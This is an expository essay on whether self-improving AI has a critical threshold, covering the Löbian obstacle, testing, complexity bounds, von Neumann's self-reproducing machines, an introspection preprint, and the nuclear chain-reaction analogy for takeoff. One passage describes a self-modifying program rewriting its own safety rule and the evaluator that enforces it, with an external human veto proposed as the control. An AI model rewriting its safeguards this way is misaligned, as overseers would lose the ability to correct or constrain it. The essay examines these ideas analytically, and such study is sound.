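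Faster proofs are useful only if the theorems are true, and the machine cannot establish that about its own logic. Schmidhuber did not expect this problem. He thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher was worth the time it took. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examined one formal model and found that naive designs fail in one of two ways. Some cannot justify obviously safe rewrites. Others put off an important task forever, which is known as the procrastination paradox.

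Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. If it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure the button gets pressed, it can wait. Each later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Yampolskiy notes that a program could put off improving itself like this. An agent needs enough trust in its successors to change at all, but if it trusts them too readily, it will form false beliefs about what they will do.

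One reply is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches basic results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility. Limited computing power does not by itself avoid the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

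Another reply, which Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, is to require only that each self-modification carry a proof of some property of the system. Amin thinks that progress in program verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. For example, a proof that a new version never overwrites its backups does not require the program to trust every proof its successors will ever write.

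How much the obstacle matters depends on whether self-improving programs will need proof. People improve their tools and methods of reasoning without proving that the result is sound, and a program could do the same. Its successor may well be better even if the program cannot prove it. The lack of proof is a more serious problem for safety, because someone who wants a guarantee that a program will keep its goals through thousands of rewrites may not be satisfied with a high probability that it will.

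### Testing and natural selection

The usual alternative to proof is to run the old and new versions on the same problems and keep whichever does better. This works well when the problems have clear scores and the test is quick. It works less well for a program that has to act over a long period, since, as Schmidhuber remarks, fully testing one strategy would take the program's whole lifetime. Programs with a broad range of abilities are also harder to compare, because a change may improve one area and worsen another. Yampolskiy adds that nobody knows how a system should test for intelligence above its own level.

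Small errors can also build up. If each change that passes the tests has a 1 percent chance of hiding a bug, the chance of at least one hidden bug after 100 changes is about 63 percent. Yampolskiy worries that such bugs might accumulate until they corrupt the program's evaluation of its successors and lead it to prefer worse versions.

In earlier work, Schmidhuber and his colleagues dealt with part of this by undoing changes. Their program modified itself freely, including the way it made modifications. From time to time it reversed any changes that had not led to a faster rate of reward, measured from the change up to the present. It could therefore reverse a change that helped at first but made later changes worse. The method relies on experience, though, which may be misleading.

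Testing may create a threshold of its own. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 changes to itself, of which 10 would help and 990 would each do about as much harm as a helpful change does good. Its test passes 90 percent of the helpful changes and 5 percent of the harmful ones. The program then adopts 9 helpful changes and about 50 harmful ones, and gets worse. If a better test passes only 0.5 percent of the harmful changes, the program adopts 9 helpful changes and about 5 harmful ones, and gets better. A program that made better proposals, with 100 helpful ones in every 1,000, would improve even with the original test, since it would adopt 90 helpful changes and 45 harmful ones.

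This fits the first premise of the critical-mass argument rather well. Below some level of accuracy, a program's changes do it more harm than good. But that level depends on the quality of both the proposals and the test, and a narrow program with a reliable test could be above it. The simulated robot arms that Kabamba and colleagues studied crossed their threshold in a similar way, by correcting errors. A program above the required accuracy might still run out of helpful changes to propose.

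Natural selection needs neither a proof nor a designed test. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, and nothing in the process has to understand why. Selection can therefore work in very simple systems, but it requires a population, and most errors produce a failed individual. It also favours whatever reproduces, which is how Barricelli ended up with parasites. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), the computer scientist Matt Mahoney deliberately left selection out when he asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement. He wanted agents that work out improvements for themselves, without a fitness function chosen by someone else or outside information on how to improve.

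### The information objection

If a program gets no outside information, it faces an objection that applies however it judges its changes. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program $p$ takes no input, makes no random choices and prints a successor $q$. Running $p$ then produces $q$, so $K(q)$ can exceed $K(p)$ by at most a small constant. If a cleverer program has to be more complex, it seems no such program can write one much cleverer than itself.

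The limit hardly loosens over many generations. Let $P_1$ write $P_2$, let $P_2$ write $P_3$, and so on. Anyone who has $P_1$ and the number $n$ can recover $P_n$ by running the programs in turn. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so

$$K(P_n)\;\le\;K(P_1)+\log_2 n+O(\log\log n),$$

where the last term covers small overheads. After a million generations, the family has gained about 20 bits and a little overhead. Mahoney proved a bound of this kind, of order $\log n$, for his formal model of self-improving programs. Yampolskiy takes it to imply that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

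An example by Peter de Blanc, quoted in *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008), shows where the extra bits come from. A machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy does the same. The line never ends, and every machine in it is different. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of $K$ or less, so at some point a machine must build one more complex than the original. But machine number one million differs from the first only in its longer model number, which uses 20 bits to record how many generations have gone by.

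McCabe thought the example correct but irrelevant, because complexity in this sense is not what matters. A billion personal computers can do far more than one, though their description is not much longer. Running a program for longer can also make it far more capable while adding little to its description. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies to someone who had used the objection to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible. A commenter on it compares two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. One has played a single game and the other $10^{20}$. Their source code differs only in the roughly four characters that set the number of games, but only the second version is already a strong player.

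The bound on complexity ignores running time, and a program can improve greatly by running faster. It can also derive consequences from information it already contains and store them. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a simulation of evolution, in which the best organism is no more complex, in this sense, than the program that ran the simulation. If the objection held, nothing interesting could evolve in such a simulation.

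A better program need not be longer. Another commenter on the reply imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other computes a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is shorter and more accurate.

Yampolskiy offers a related argument that needs no mathematics. If a program can solve a problem by rewriting itself, then the rewriting is part of how it solves the problem, so it could solve the problem all along. This is true in one sense, but by the same reasoning a newborn baby can already do calculus. The argument also leaves out what people want to know, which is what the system can do now and how soon it could do more.

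The bound does limit what a sealed program can find out. If someone flips a coin and hides it, the program cannot work out how it landed, and neither can a cleverer successor that it builds, because that information has to come from outside. Most proposed self-improving systems are not sealed, however. They read documents, run experiments and train on data, and this input adds to the limit. One gigabyte of input holds up to 8 billion bits, while a sealed program gains about 20 bits in a million generations.

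Mahoney's model deliberately excludes all of this. Later in 2008 he listed machine learning, human education and evolution among the things he would not count as recursive self-improvement. On the mailing list, *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) objected that a program that rewrites itself does not really differ from one that works on its data. Mahoney conceded that, by his definitions, a self-improving program was the same as any program whose output would improve if it ran longer.

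Mahoney guessed in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement* that the lower limit on a self-improving program's complexity might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language plus that of a model of the environment. A simple programming language has a short description, but the size of the environment model is unknown and depends on how much of the world a program has to understand before it can improve itself.

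## Attempts to apply von Neumann's threshold to AI software

Von Neumann lectured about machines that assemble other machines, but later writers have connected his threshold with self-improving software. Yampolskiy opens his 2015 survey by quoting the "critical size" passage alongside Good's on the intelligence explosion and Minsky's on the threshold for self-improving programs. He presents the three as similar arguments and remarks that all appeared in 1966.

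The arguments are similar, but von Neumann's is about building a machine from a plan, while the other two are about coming up with a better plan. Yampolskiy doesn't think von Neumann settled whether a system of any ability can deliberately invent a more capable one, and calls this the field's fundamental open problem. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) divides von Neumann's own problem in much the same way. Von Neumann solved self-reproduction explicitly, but he explained the growth of complexity only in principle and described no implementation.

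### Whether Good, Minsky or Yudkowsky drew on von Neumann

The shared publication date is a coincidence. Von Neumann described the threshold at a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, in a talk printed in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and again in Illinois in 1949. Good finished the first draft of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in April 1963. Good and Minsky could both have read the printed Pasadena talk.

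Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists von Neumann's two talks as a "precursor idea to intelligence explosion", which is a claim about who came first. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article by pedrochaves and others that summarises Muehlhauser's work, goes further and says that Good based his work on von Neumann's speculations. The article gives no evidence for this, and Muehlhauser's timeline doesn't say it.

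Good's essay is weak evidence to the contrary. When he introduces the intelligence explosion, Good cites three earlier pieces, all his own, and finds it "curious" that people so seldom make the point outside science fiction. He probably would not have written that if he thought von Neumann had already made the point, though he may have read von Neumann and thought the subject was different.

There seems to be no direct evidence that Minsky or Yudkowsky took the idea from von Neumann either. Minsky's remark that the programs of his day could improve only much simpler programs resembles von Neumann's degenerative synthesis, but someone who worked with those programs every day could have noticed this on his own.

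### From self-reproduction to self-simulation

The most explicit attempt to apply the threshold to AI is a July 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues. They accept that physical self-reproduction is irrelevant to software and propose that introspection, by which they mean a program's ability to simulate itself, could play the same role. They argue that just as von Neumann's machine needs a description of its own structure, a self-improving program needs a model of its own behaviour, including how it handles inputs, where it makes mistakes and what would happen if some part of it changed. Nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

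They match the parts of the two designs as follows:

| Von Neumann's machine | The introspective program |
|---|---|
| Constructor $A$ builds a machine from its description | A simulator runs a program from its source code |
| Copier $B$ duplicates the description | A "copier and feeder" copies the source code and passes it to the simulator |
| Controller $C$ runs the other two in order | A supervisor does the same |
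| The description covers $A+B+C$ | The description covers the simulator, the copier and feeder, and the supervisor |
| $D$ is any additional machine | An evaluator $V$ and a modifier $M$ |

The program reads its own source code, simulates it for at most $T$ steps, scores the result and writes a new version. If $e_i$ is the source code in round $i$, then

$$e_{i+1}=M(V(f_T(e_i))),$$

where $f_T$ is the simulator with its time limit. The source code travels along with the results, so the modifier has something to edit. Without a time limit, a simulation that never finished would hold up the loop forever.

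The preprint derives the first such program from Kleene's recursion theorem, but the equation in its main text needs a small correction. The equation applies the theorem directly to the procedure that modifies a program, which only gives a program whose behavior the modification doesn't change. Applying the theorem instead to a procedure that takes $x$ and returns the program "print the modified version of $x$" gives a program that prints a modified version of itself. The definition in the preprint's appendix works this way.

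The last row of the table shows a more serious difficulty. Von Neumann's machine is past the construction threshold without $D$, but in the introspective program, the evaluator and modifier take the place of $D$ and do all the improving. The analogy is therefore least informative about these two components, which matter most for AI.

Zhang and colleagues also state their threshold in two different ways. The informal version is a critical-mass argument, in which errors build up and progress stalls below a critical level of self-modelling, while each round at or above that level brings "genuine capability gains". The formal conjecture is only that a system cannot sustain recursive self-*modification* unless it starts with the introspective architecture. Zhang and colleagues add that this does not guarantee better performance, which depends on the evaluator, the modifier and the objective. Their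 theorems support parts of the formal version.

### What an introspective program can reach

According to the completeness theorem, an introspective program can reach any source code whatever through a finite series of self-modifications. Every program along the way, except perhaps the last, must still be an introspective self-improver. The proof goes like this:

1. Give the program an evaluator that accepts everything.
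2. Give it a modifier that works through all possible strings of text in order of length, storing each in a spare part of the program.
3. Once the desired program turns up in storage, switch to a modifier that simply outputs it.

The theorem is too strong as a statement about every introspective program. Under the preprint's definitions, a program's stored evaluator and modifier determine its next version, so a program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged will never become a different program. The proof supplies the evaluator and modifiers it needs, so it establishes that the architecture can reach any program if someone chooses the right evaluator and modifiers.

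Being able to reach every program also doesn't imply improvement, since the reachable programs include one that prints "hello" and stops. The method in the proof would be hopeless in practice. Starting from an empty store, it would take more than $10^{2400}$ steps to reach a particular one-kilobyte program. Yampolskiy suggests that brute-force search might discover a seed AI if the smallest possible one is very short, but it would have to be far shorter than a kilobyte.

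The proof does contain one useful technique, for replacing the part of a program that does the editing. The program stores the new editor as inactive data, redirects control to it, and only then overwrites the old one. This prevents the program from rewriting an instruction while carrying it out, but it doesn't protect against a new editor that is worse than the old one.

The preprint also includes a theorem that no evaluator can decide, for every possible program, whether the program meets a given standard of performance. This follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result about the limits of computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging only what a program does within a time limit of $T$ steps, so a program that behaved well until then and crashed on the next step would pass. The theorem is less of an obstacle than it may appear, because an AI can discard the programs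 it cannot assess, as long as enough good ones are left.

The paper also shows that with a proof checker as the evaluator and a proof searcher as the modifier, the program is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It then has the same guarantee about the quality of each rewrite, but still no guarantee that it will make any.

*When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) proposes a different formal threshold. It models an AI agent that feeds its outputs back as inputs. Under the model's assumptions, the agent's internal complexity grows without bound once its integration of information passes a certain level. This result has the same gap as the completeness theorem, since a system can become more complex without becoming better at improving itself.

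### What the necessity theorem assumes

The necessity theorem goes in the other direction. According to the theorem, every finite program that can write any content to any part of its own code must have a body, a description of the whole body and an interpreter that expands the description. The theorem assumes that nobody gives the program its own source code and that the program computes each change itself, which excludes random damage and edits by someone else.

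The proof uses the fact that one possible edit is to change nothing. To output the result of that edit, the program has to output all of its own source code. It can't contain a literal copy of its whole code, since the copy would be as long as the whole, so it must store a description of the body and expand it, much as a quine does.

Taken literally, the definition is impossible to satisfy, because it requires the program to keep its powers of self-modification after every edit, and one possible edit replaces the entire program with blanks. The definition is presumably meant to cover only edits that leave those powers intact.

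Even on that reading, the theorem shows only that a self-modifying program needs access to its own text, not that it needs introspection. That access takes very little code, as the 31-character quine demonstrates, and a program could reproduce its code perfectly without modelling what any of it does. The conjecture is interesting because it claims that a program must simulate its own behaviour, which the proof does not establish.

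The theorem's condition is also stronger than improvement requires. Von Neumann's evolving machines keep their constructor, copier and controller almost unchanged, and all the useful variation happens in $D$. A program that could rewrite only its problem-solving methods might improve for a long time before the parts it couldn't change limited it.

Real AI systems don't satisfy the first assumption. An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that prompts the model, gives it tools and runs its output. When an agent edits its scaffold, it usually opens a file that the operating system supplies. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a system is not autonomous, because it still depends on outside support. But depending on an operating system, unlike depending on a team of engineers, would do nothing to slow a takeoff.

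Outside tests and rewards, by contrast, are compatible with the theorem, provided that the program works out the edit itself. The paper still treats a system with an external judge as less than fully autonomous. Here too, the system's autonomy depends on the judge. Judging requires people if a panel reviews the code, but not if a computer checks whether it runs faster.

Zhang and colleagues' treatment of random change fits poorly with von Neumann's account. They assign blind modification to his degenerative regime, below the threshold, but his self-reproducing machines, which are above the threshold, can pass on mutations. Elsewhere in the preprint, Zhang and colleagues themselves describe how such machines turn random alterations into useful ones.

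Zhang and colleagues also argue that if a program can rewrite all of its code, a safety rule stored there cannot guarantee safety, because the program could rewrite both the rule and any evaluator that enforces it. They conclude that something outside the program, which the program cannot change, must enforce the rule, and they recommend a human veto over self-modifications. This argument holds up better than the preprint's theorems because it requires only that the program *could* rewrite the rule.

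### How well language models know themselves

Zhang and colleagues next review the evidence on whether language models can introspect. They divide introspection into the abilities to model oneself, predict one's own behaviour, detect one's own errors and modify oneself accordingly.

Models can, to some extent, assess their own knowledge. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues review, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models are better at judging their own answers and predicting the limits of their competence. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) identified internal signals that distinguish things a model has knowledge of from things it doesn't. Altering those signals changed how often the model made up answers.

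The evidence about self-prediction conflicts. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first had information about itself that outsiders lacked. But Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found that a model could predict its own grammatical judgements no better than another model with equivalent knowledge could. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can accurately describe tendencies acquired in training, such as a preference for risk.

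Error detection looks weaker. Lu and colleagues (2025) described cases in which a model's flawed reflection on its own reasoning reinforced its mistakes. In most attempts at self-modification, the last of the four abilities, improvement has levelled off early.

The paper calls this "quasi-introspection", self-knowledge that is partial, approximate and limited to certain areas. It suggests three reasons for these limits. A model has no access to its full set of weights, which are far too numerous to fit in the text it can take in at once. A single pass through the network allows only limited computation, though reasoning in writing partly gets around this. And when a model reports that it is uncertain, it may just be repeating the way people write about uncertainty.

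The review describes current models reasonably well, but it doesn't test the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues say they didn't intend it to. A test would have to check whether systems with more self-knowledge keep improving for longer than systems with less. If every system so far is below the threshold, there are none above it to compare them with.

The verdict also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A language model on its own cannot inspect its weights, but a computing cluster that contains the model, its training code, its weights and the programs that test it can read every file that defines the model and run copies of it on any problem. The cluster still might not understand the weights, but it would have access to them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the boundary requires care, because moving functions into the surroundings makes the self-referential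 part simpler but less adaptable.

### Improving a successor without a full self-model

People have trained better and better language models without being able to simulate their own brains, and without needing to understand the finished models completely. They chose designs and data, ran the training and tested the results. An AI could train its successor the same way. It would need to know a great deal about training networks, but not much about itself.

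One could object that this isn't self-improvement, since the engineers themselves don't change. Yampolskiy makes a related point that programmers carry their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He takes this as a reason to doubt that human-level ability is enough to start the process. But improvement can continue without any system altering itself, if each AI trains a better successor that then takes over training the next one.

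If self-improvement requires full self-understanding, it might even stop. Yampolskiy suggests that as a system becomes more complex, the intelligence it needs to understand itself may grow exponentially. A program that could once analyse itself completely might then lose that ability as it improves. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Zhang and colleagues hold that a program crosses their threshold only once, because each version passes on the machinery for reading and changing its code. But a program can keep this machinery even if its understanding of itself doesn't keep up with its complexity.

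Self-knowledge would probably still help. An AI that could tell which problems it tends to get wrong would choose better training data for its successor, and one that could predict the effect of a change would waste fewer experiments. A system can have either ability to any degree. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the ability to self-improve jumps at some level of introspection or rises gradually. If it rises gradually, more self-knowledge would make improvement faster, but there would be no critical level of introspection.

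## The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

A gradual rise in ability can still have abrupt effects, and the standard comparison is with a pile of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The pile's multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each split causes, and it rises slowly past 1 as uranium is added.

### Turing's subcritical minds

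Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a computer can do only what people order it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing suggested that the machine might also be like a pile below the critical size, where a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably grow until it destroyed the pile.

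Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to one produces on average "less than one idea in reply". A "smallish proportion" are supercritical and may respond to one idea with a whole theory. Animals seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?" but left the question open. He described this passage and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief", not as convincing arguments.

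Turing's question is about producing ideas, not about ability. Turning one idea into a theory does not by itself make someone better at having ideas. If Turing was right, some people are already supercritical, and their intelligence has not exploded. A machine that was supercritical in his sense might also write a great deal of theory without becoming more intelligent. For a critical-mass argument to hold, the ideas would have to be about how to improve the machine, and enough of them would have to work.

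### Chicago Pile-1 in the debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. They later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began by arguing that when two tools each help people improve the other, both may get better quickly for a while. But he thought such bursts of improvement "usually run out quickly", and he counted only three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

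Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help them build better tools. In 1968 they gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

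Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that the multiplication factor would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team pulled out the last control rod in steps. Each time, the radiation rose and levelled off. Before the final pull, of twelve inches, Fermi said it would now keep climbing. The intensity then doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

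The neutron multiplication factor that day was 1.0006. Yudkowsky pointed out that a factor of 0.9994, though almost the same, would have had a completely different result, and that anyone who expected a pile of 57 layers to behave much like one of 56 would have been badly wrong.

A week later, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky used uranium to explain how an AI could cross the threshold without first becoming smarter. In his example, an AI is improving itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Each improvement to its code now affects far more computing, so it is more likely to lead to others, just as a neutron in a bigger pile passes through more uranium. Yudkowsky did not expect this to work for an AI that was simply stupid, but in his example extra hardware pushes the factor past 1 without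 broadening the AI's abilities. The uranium comparison therefore does not by itself support the premise that the threshold is one of general ability.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that a pile needs no new ingredient to become supercritical, since a little more of the same uranium moves the neutron multiplication factor smoothly from just below 1 to just above it. They call this a "threshold effect" and think AI will probably show one, either through AIs building smarter AIs or in the way human intelligence pulled ahead of that of other apes. They also say that nobody knows where AI's thresholds are, and that their case for the danger of superintelligence would hold even if progress were slow.

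The comparison is with a reactor, not with the sudden jump in explosive power that came with the atomic bomb. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this jump had little to do with critical mass. Older explosives also worked by chain reaction, but the reactions were chemical, and nuclear reactions happen to release vastly more energy, with nothing in between. She saw no obvious equivalent of this gap in AI.

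### The mathematics of a chain

A chain reaction is what mathematicians call a branching process. Each event leads to some random number of events in the next round, independently of the other events, and the average of that number is the multiplication factor, $m$. One event leads on average to $m$ events after one round, $m^2$ after two, and so on. If $m$ is below 1, the average total, including the first event, is

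$$1+m+m^2+m^3+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

When $m$ is 0.9 the total is 10, and when $m$ is 0.99 it is 100. A subcritical process can therefore multiply the effect of each outside input. In an AI laboratory, these inputs might be the improvements that human researchers find. If each one leads to 10 in all, the laboratory gets ten times as many improvements as the researchers would find alone, but the improvements stop soon after the researchers leave.

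*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress with a factor of this kind. In one scenario, the factor stays below 1, but feedback still brings general AI about 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence about 22 years earlier than in the same model without feedback. In another, the factor rises slightly above 1 and no obvious takeoff follows. The dates depend on the model's settings, so they are not much use as forecasts.

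When $m$ is above 1, the average size of a generation keeps growing. At $m = 1.01$, it is only 2.7 events after 100 rounds but about 21,000 after 1,000. Both this growth and the decline at $m = 0.99$ are easy to miss at first.

Averages also hide how often a single chain dies out when $m$ is slightly above 1. Suppose that each event leads either to two further events, with a probability of 50.5 percent, or to none. Then $m$ is 1.01. Let $q$ be the probability that a chain starting from one event eventually dies out. Either the first event leads to nothing, or it leads to two events whose chains both die out, so

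$$q=0.495+0.505\,q^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and $0.495/0.505$. When $m$ is above 1, the smaller one is correct, so $q$ is about 0.98. A young chain has only a few events in each round, so a little bad luck can end it. In the thousandth round, about 98 chains in 100 are extinct and the other 2 have around a million events each, which is why the average is 21,000.

This sort of luck is unimportant when many chains start at once. With 1,000 chains, the probability that all of them die out is about 2 in a billion. On its first day Chicago Pile-1 reached about half a watt, or roughly 16 billion atoms splitting every second, so Fermi had no need to worry that the reaction would die out by chance.

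Self-improving programs might not involve such large numbers. If $m$ is 0.99 under the same two-or-none rule, just over half of all chains end with the first event, but about 1 in 60 runs to more than 1,000 events. So a single run of improvements, whether long or short, does not establish whether a process is supercritical or subcritical. The failure of Engelbart's team is evidence against a factor far above 1, but it does not distinguish 0.99 from 1.01. Someone would have to count what followed from about 10,000 improvements to tell those two values apart with reasonable confidence under this rule.

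### How Fermi's team found the critical layer

Fermi's team could measure well enough to predict the layer at which the factor would reach 1. Henry Smyth described the method in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American report on the bomb project. Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. Because this reading would head towards infinity as the factor approached 1, they plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the reading, and extended the curve to the layer where it would reach zero.

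They needed these measurements because their earlier calculations had underestimated the factor. The pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares credit the experiment's safety to Fermi's understanding, and they think nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. That is fair, but Fermi's understanding included knowing what to measure as the pile grew.

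The team located the threshold while the pile was still below it, which is a problem for anyone who uses the pile to argue that experience below a threshold is a poor guide to what happens above it. People might also notice AI approaching a threshold if the factor rose slowly. As it went from 0.9 to 0.99, the total number of improvements that followed from each one would rise from 10 to 100. They would have much less warning if the factor jumped, as it does in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that suddenly gets 10,000 times the computing power.

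### Where research differs from a reactor

In a reactor, one atom splitting is much like another, so physicists can track the chain reaction by counting splits. Improvements to an AI differ in size, so counting them can mislead. If one improvement of 10 percent leads to three improvements of 1 percent each, the count has tripled, but the total gain has shrunk by more than two-thirds.

The size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, so they may disagree about whether successive improvements are getting smaller.

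Improvements also differ in kind. Suppose that each improvement in chip design leads to two improvements in software, and each improvement in software leads to an average of 0.4 improvements in chip design. A full trip around the loop multiplies the number of improvements by 0.8, so the process dies out, even though the first step alone looks supercritical. Hanson's storms of mutually improving tools could die out in the same way.

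Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2008. He did not expect an AI's growth to be as smooth as a reactor's, because a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code and has to invent a new one each time. He thought one could still ask what the AI's average factor was. One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that Fermi's model had predicted what would happen at a particular layer, while Yudkowsky had only given general reasons to distrust predictions. Another reader defended Yudkowsky but agreed that he had not yet produced a model that would yield numbers.

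An average is also less useful if it keeps changing. During the first run, the pile used up a negligible fraction of its uranium, so the factor stayed constant and the team could extrapolate. In research, the factor may fall as people and programs use up the easy opportunities, or rise as the tools get better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

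Even when the multiplication factor is constant, how fast a reaction grows also depends on how long each round takes. At a factor of 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double. Since the pile doubled in two minutes, its average round must have lasted about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out the moment an atom splits. A small percentage come out later, and these delayed neutrons slowed the pile's growth because the prompt ones could not sustain the reaction alone. Smyth reported that with one rod a centimetre past the critical position, doubling took about four hours. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a factor about 0.65 percent higher would have made the pile "prompt critical". The prompt neutrons would then have sustained the reaction without the delayed ones, and it would have grown far too fast to control by hand.

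AI research also has fast and slow loops. An AI might improve its scaffold in seconds, but a better way to train a model from scratch takes months to produce results, and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. Growth would be very fast if the fast loops were supercritical by themselves, but if they needed the slow loops to bring the factor above 1, the slow loops would limit the speed of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the fastest loops will run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, since each covers only a tiny part of what makes AI research better.

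The length of a round also affects Yudkowsky's argument that a gentle takeoff is unlikely. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* that self-improvement should either peter out or explode, because only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would let it through the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader asked how he could claim this while denying that anyone could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. He replied that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go.

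The keyhole's size can be worked out for a constant factor. Suppose that a takeoff is gentle if the number of improvements per round doubles no more than once a month and no less than once a decade. If a round lasts a day, the factor has to be between about 1.0002 and 1.023, which is a narrow target. If a round lasts a month, anything from about 1.006 to 2 will do. So the keyhole is small only if the rounds are short. (Yudkowsky could reply that the factor will not stay constant, and that an AI would soon leave either range.)

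### A ratio and a level of complexity

Von Neumann's threshold is a level of complexity, while a reactor's is a ratio, though some writers treat them as the same idea. Von Neumann asked whether a machine can build another as complex as itself. That question hardly arises in a reactor, because a neutron from a split atom can split atoms just as the previous neutron did, so all that matters is how many neutrons follow.

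A machine can be above the level while the ratio is below 1. In the design from von Neumann's lecture, each machine has exactly one offspring, so the ratio is 1. If one construction in ten failed, the ratio would be 0.9, and a line of machines would die out after ten on average, even though every machine could build its equal. Burks's extra copy of the description, which keeps the parent fertile, would raise the ratio to 1.9 at the same failure rate.

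The ratio can also be high for a while below the level. Suppose a robot builds 100 lathes, each lathe builds 100 presses, and the presses make only spoons. The number of machines grows a hundredfold in each of two rounds, then stops growing because each generation was simpler than the one before.

Current talk about AI "going critical" conflates the two. In *Has AI Gone Critical* (2026), Audrey Tang describes the usual definition as the moment when a model can train a stronger successor without people, and that successor can build an even stronger one. Tang recalls that many people wondered whether this had happened in July 2026, when OpenAI demonstrated a large model carrying out the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself. But a large model that trains a smaller one has not produced its equal, and a single step is very little evidence about a ratio.

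Even a line of models that fully met the definition could level off, like Good's series of machines, if each gain were smaller than the last.

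## Diminishing returns and the condition for compounding

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) called this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Suppose people build a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than the cleverest person. If the thesis is true, this machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the successor can do the same, and the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as any person. But the gains might instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. No machine in that series would be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the cleverest person.

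Chalmers pointed out that the thesis needs to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for one type of AI. Whether it holds depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis. He expected a 10 percent gain in ability to produce so many breakthroughs that the next gain would be well over 10 percent. As an example, he thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

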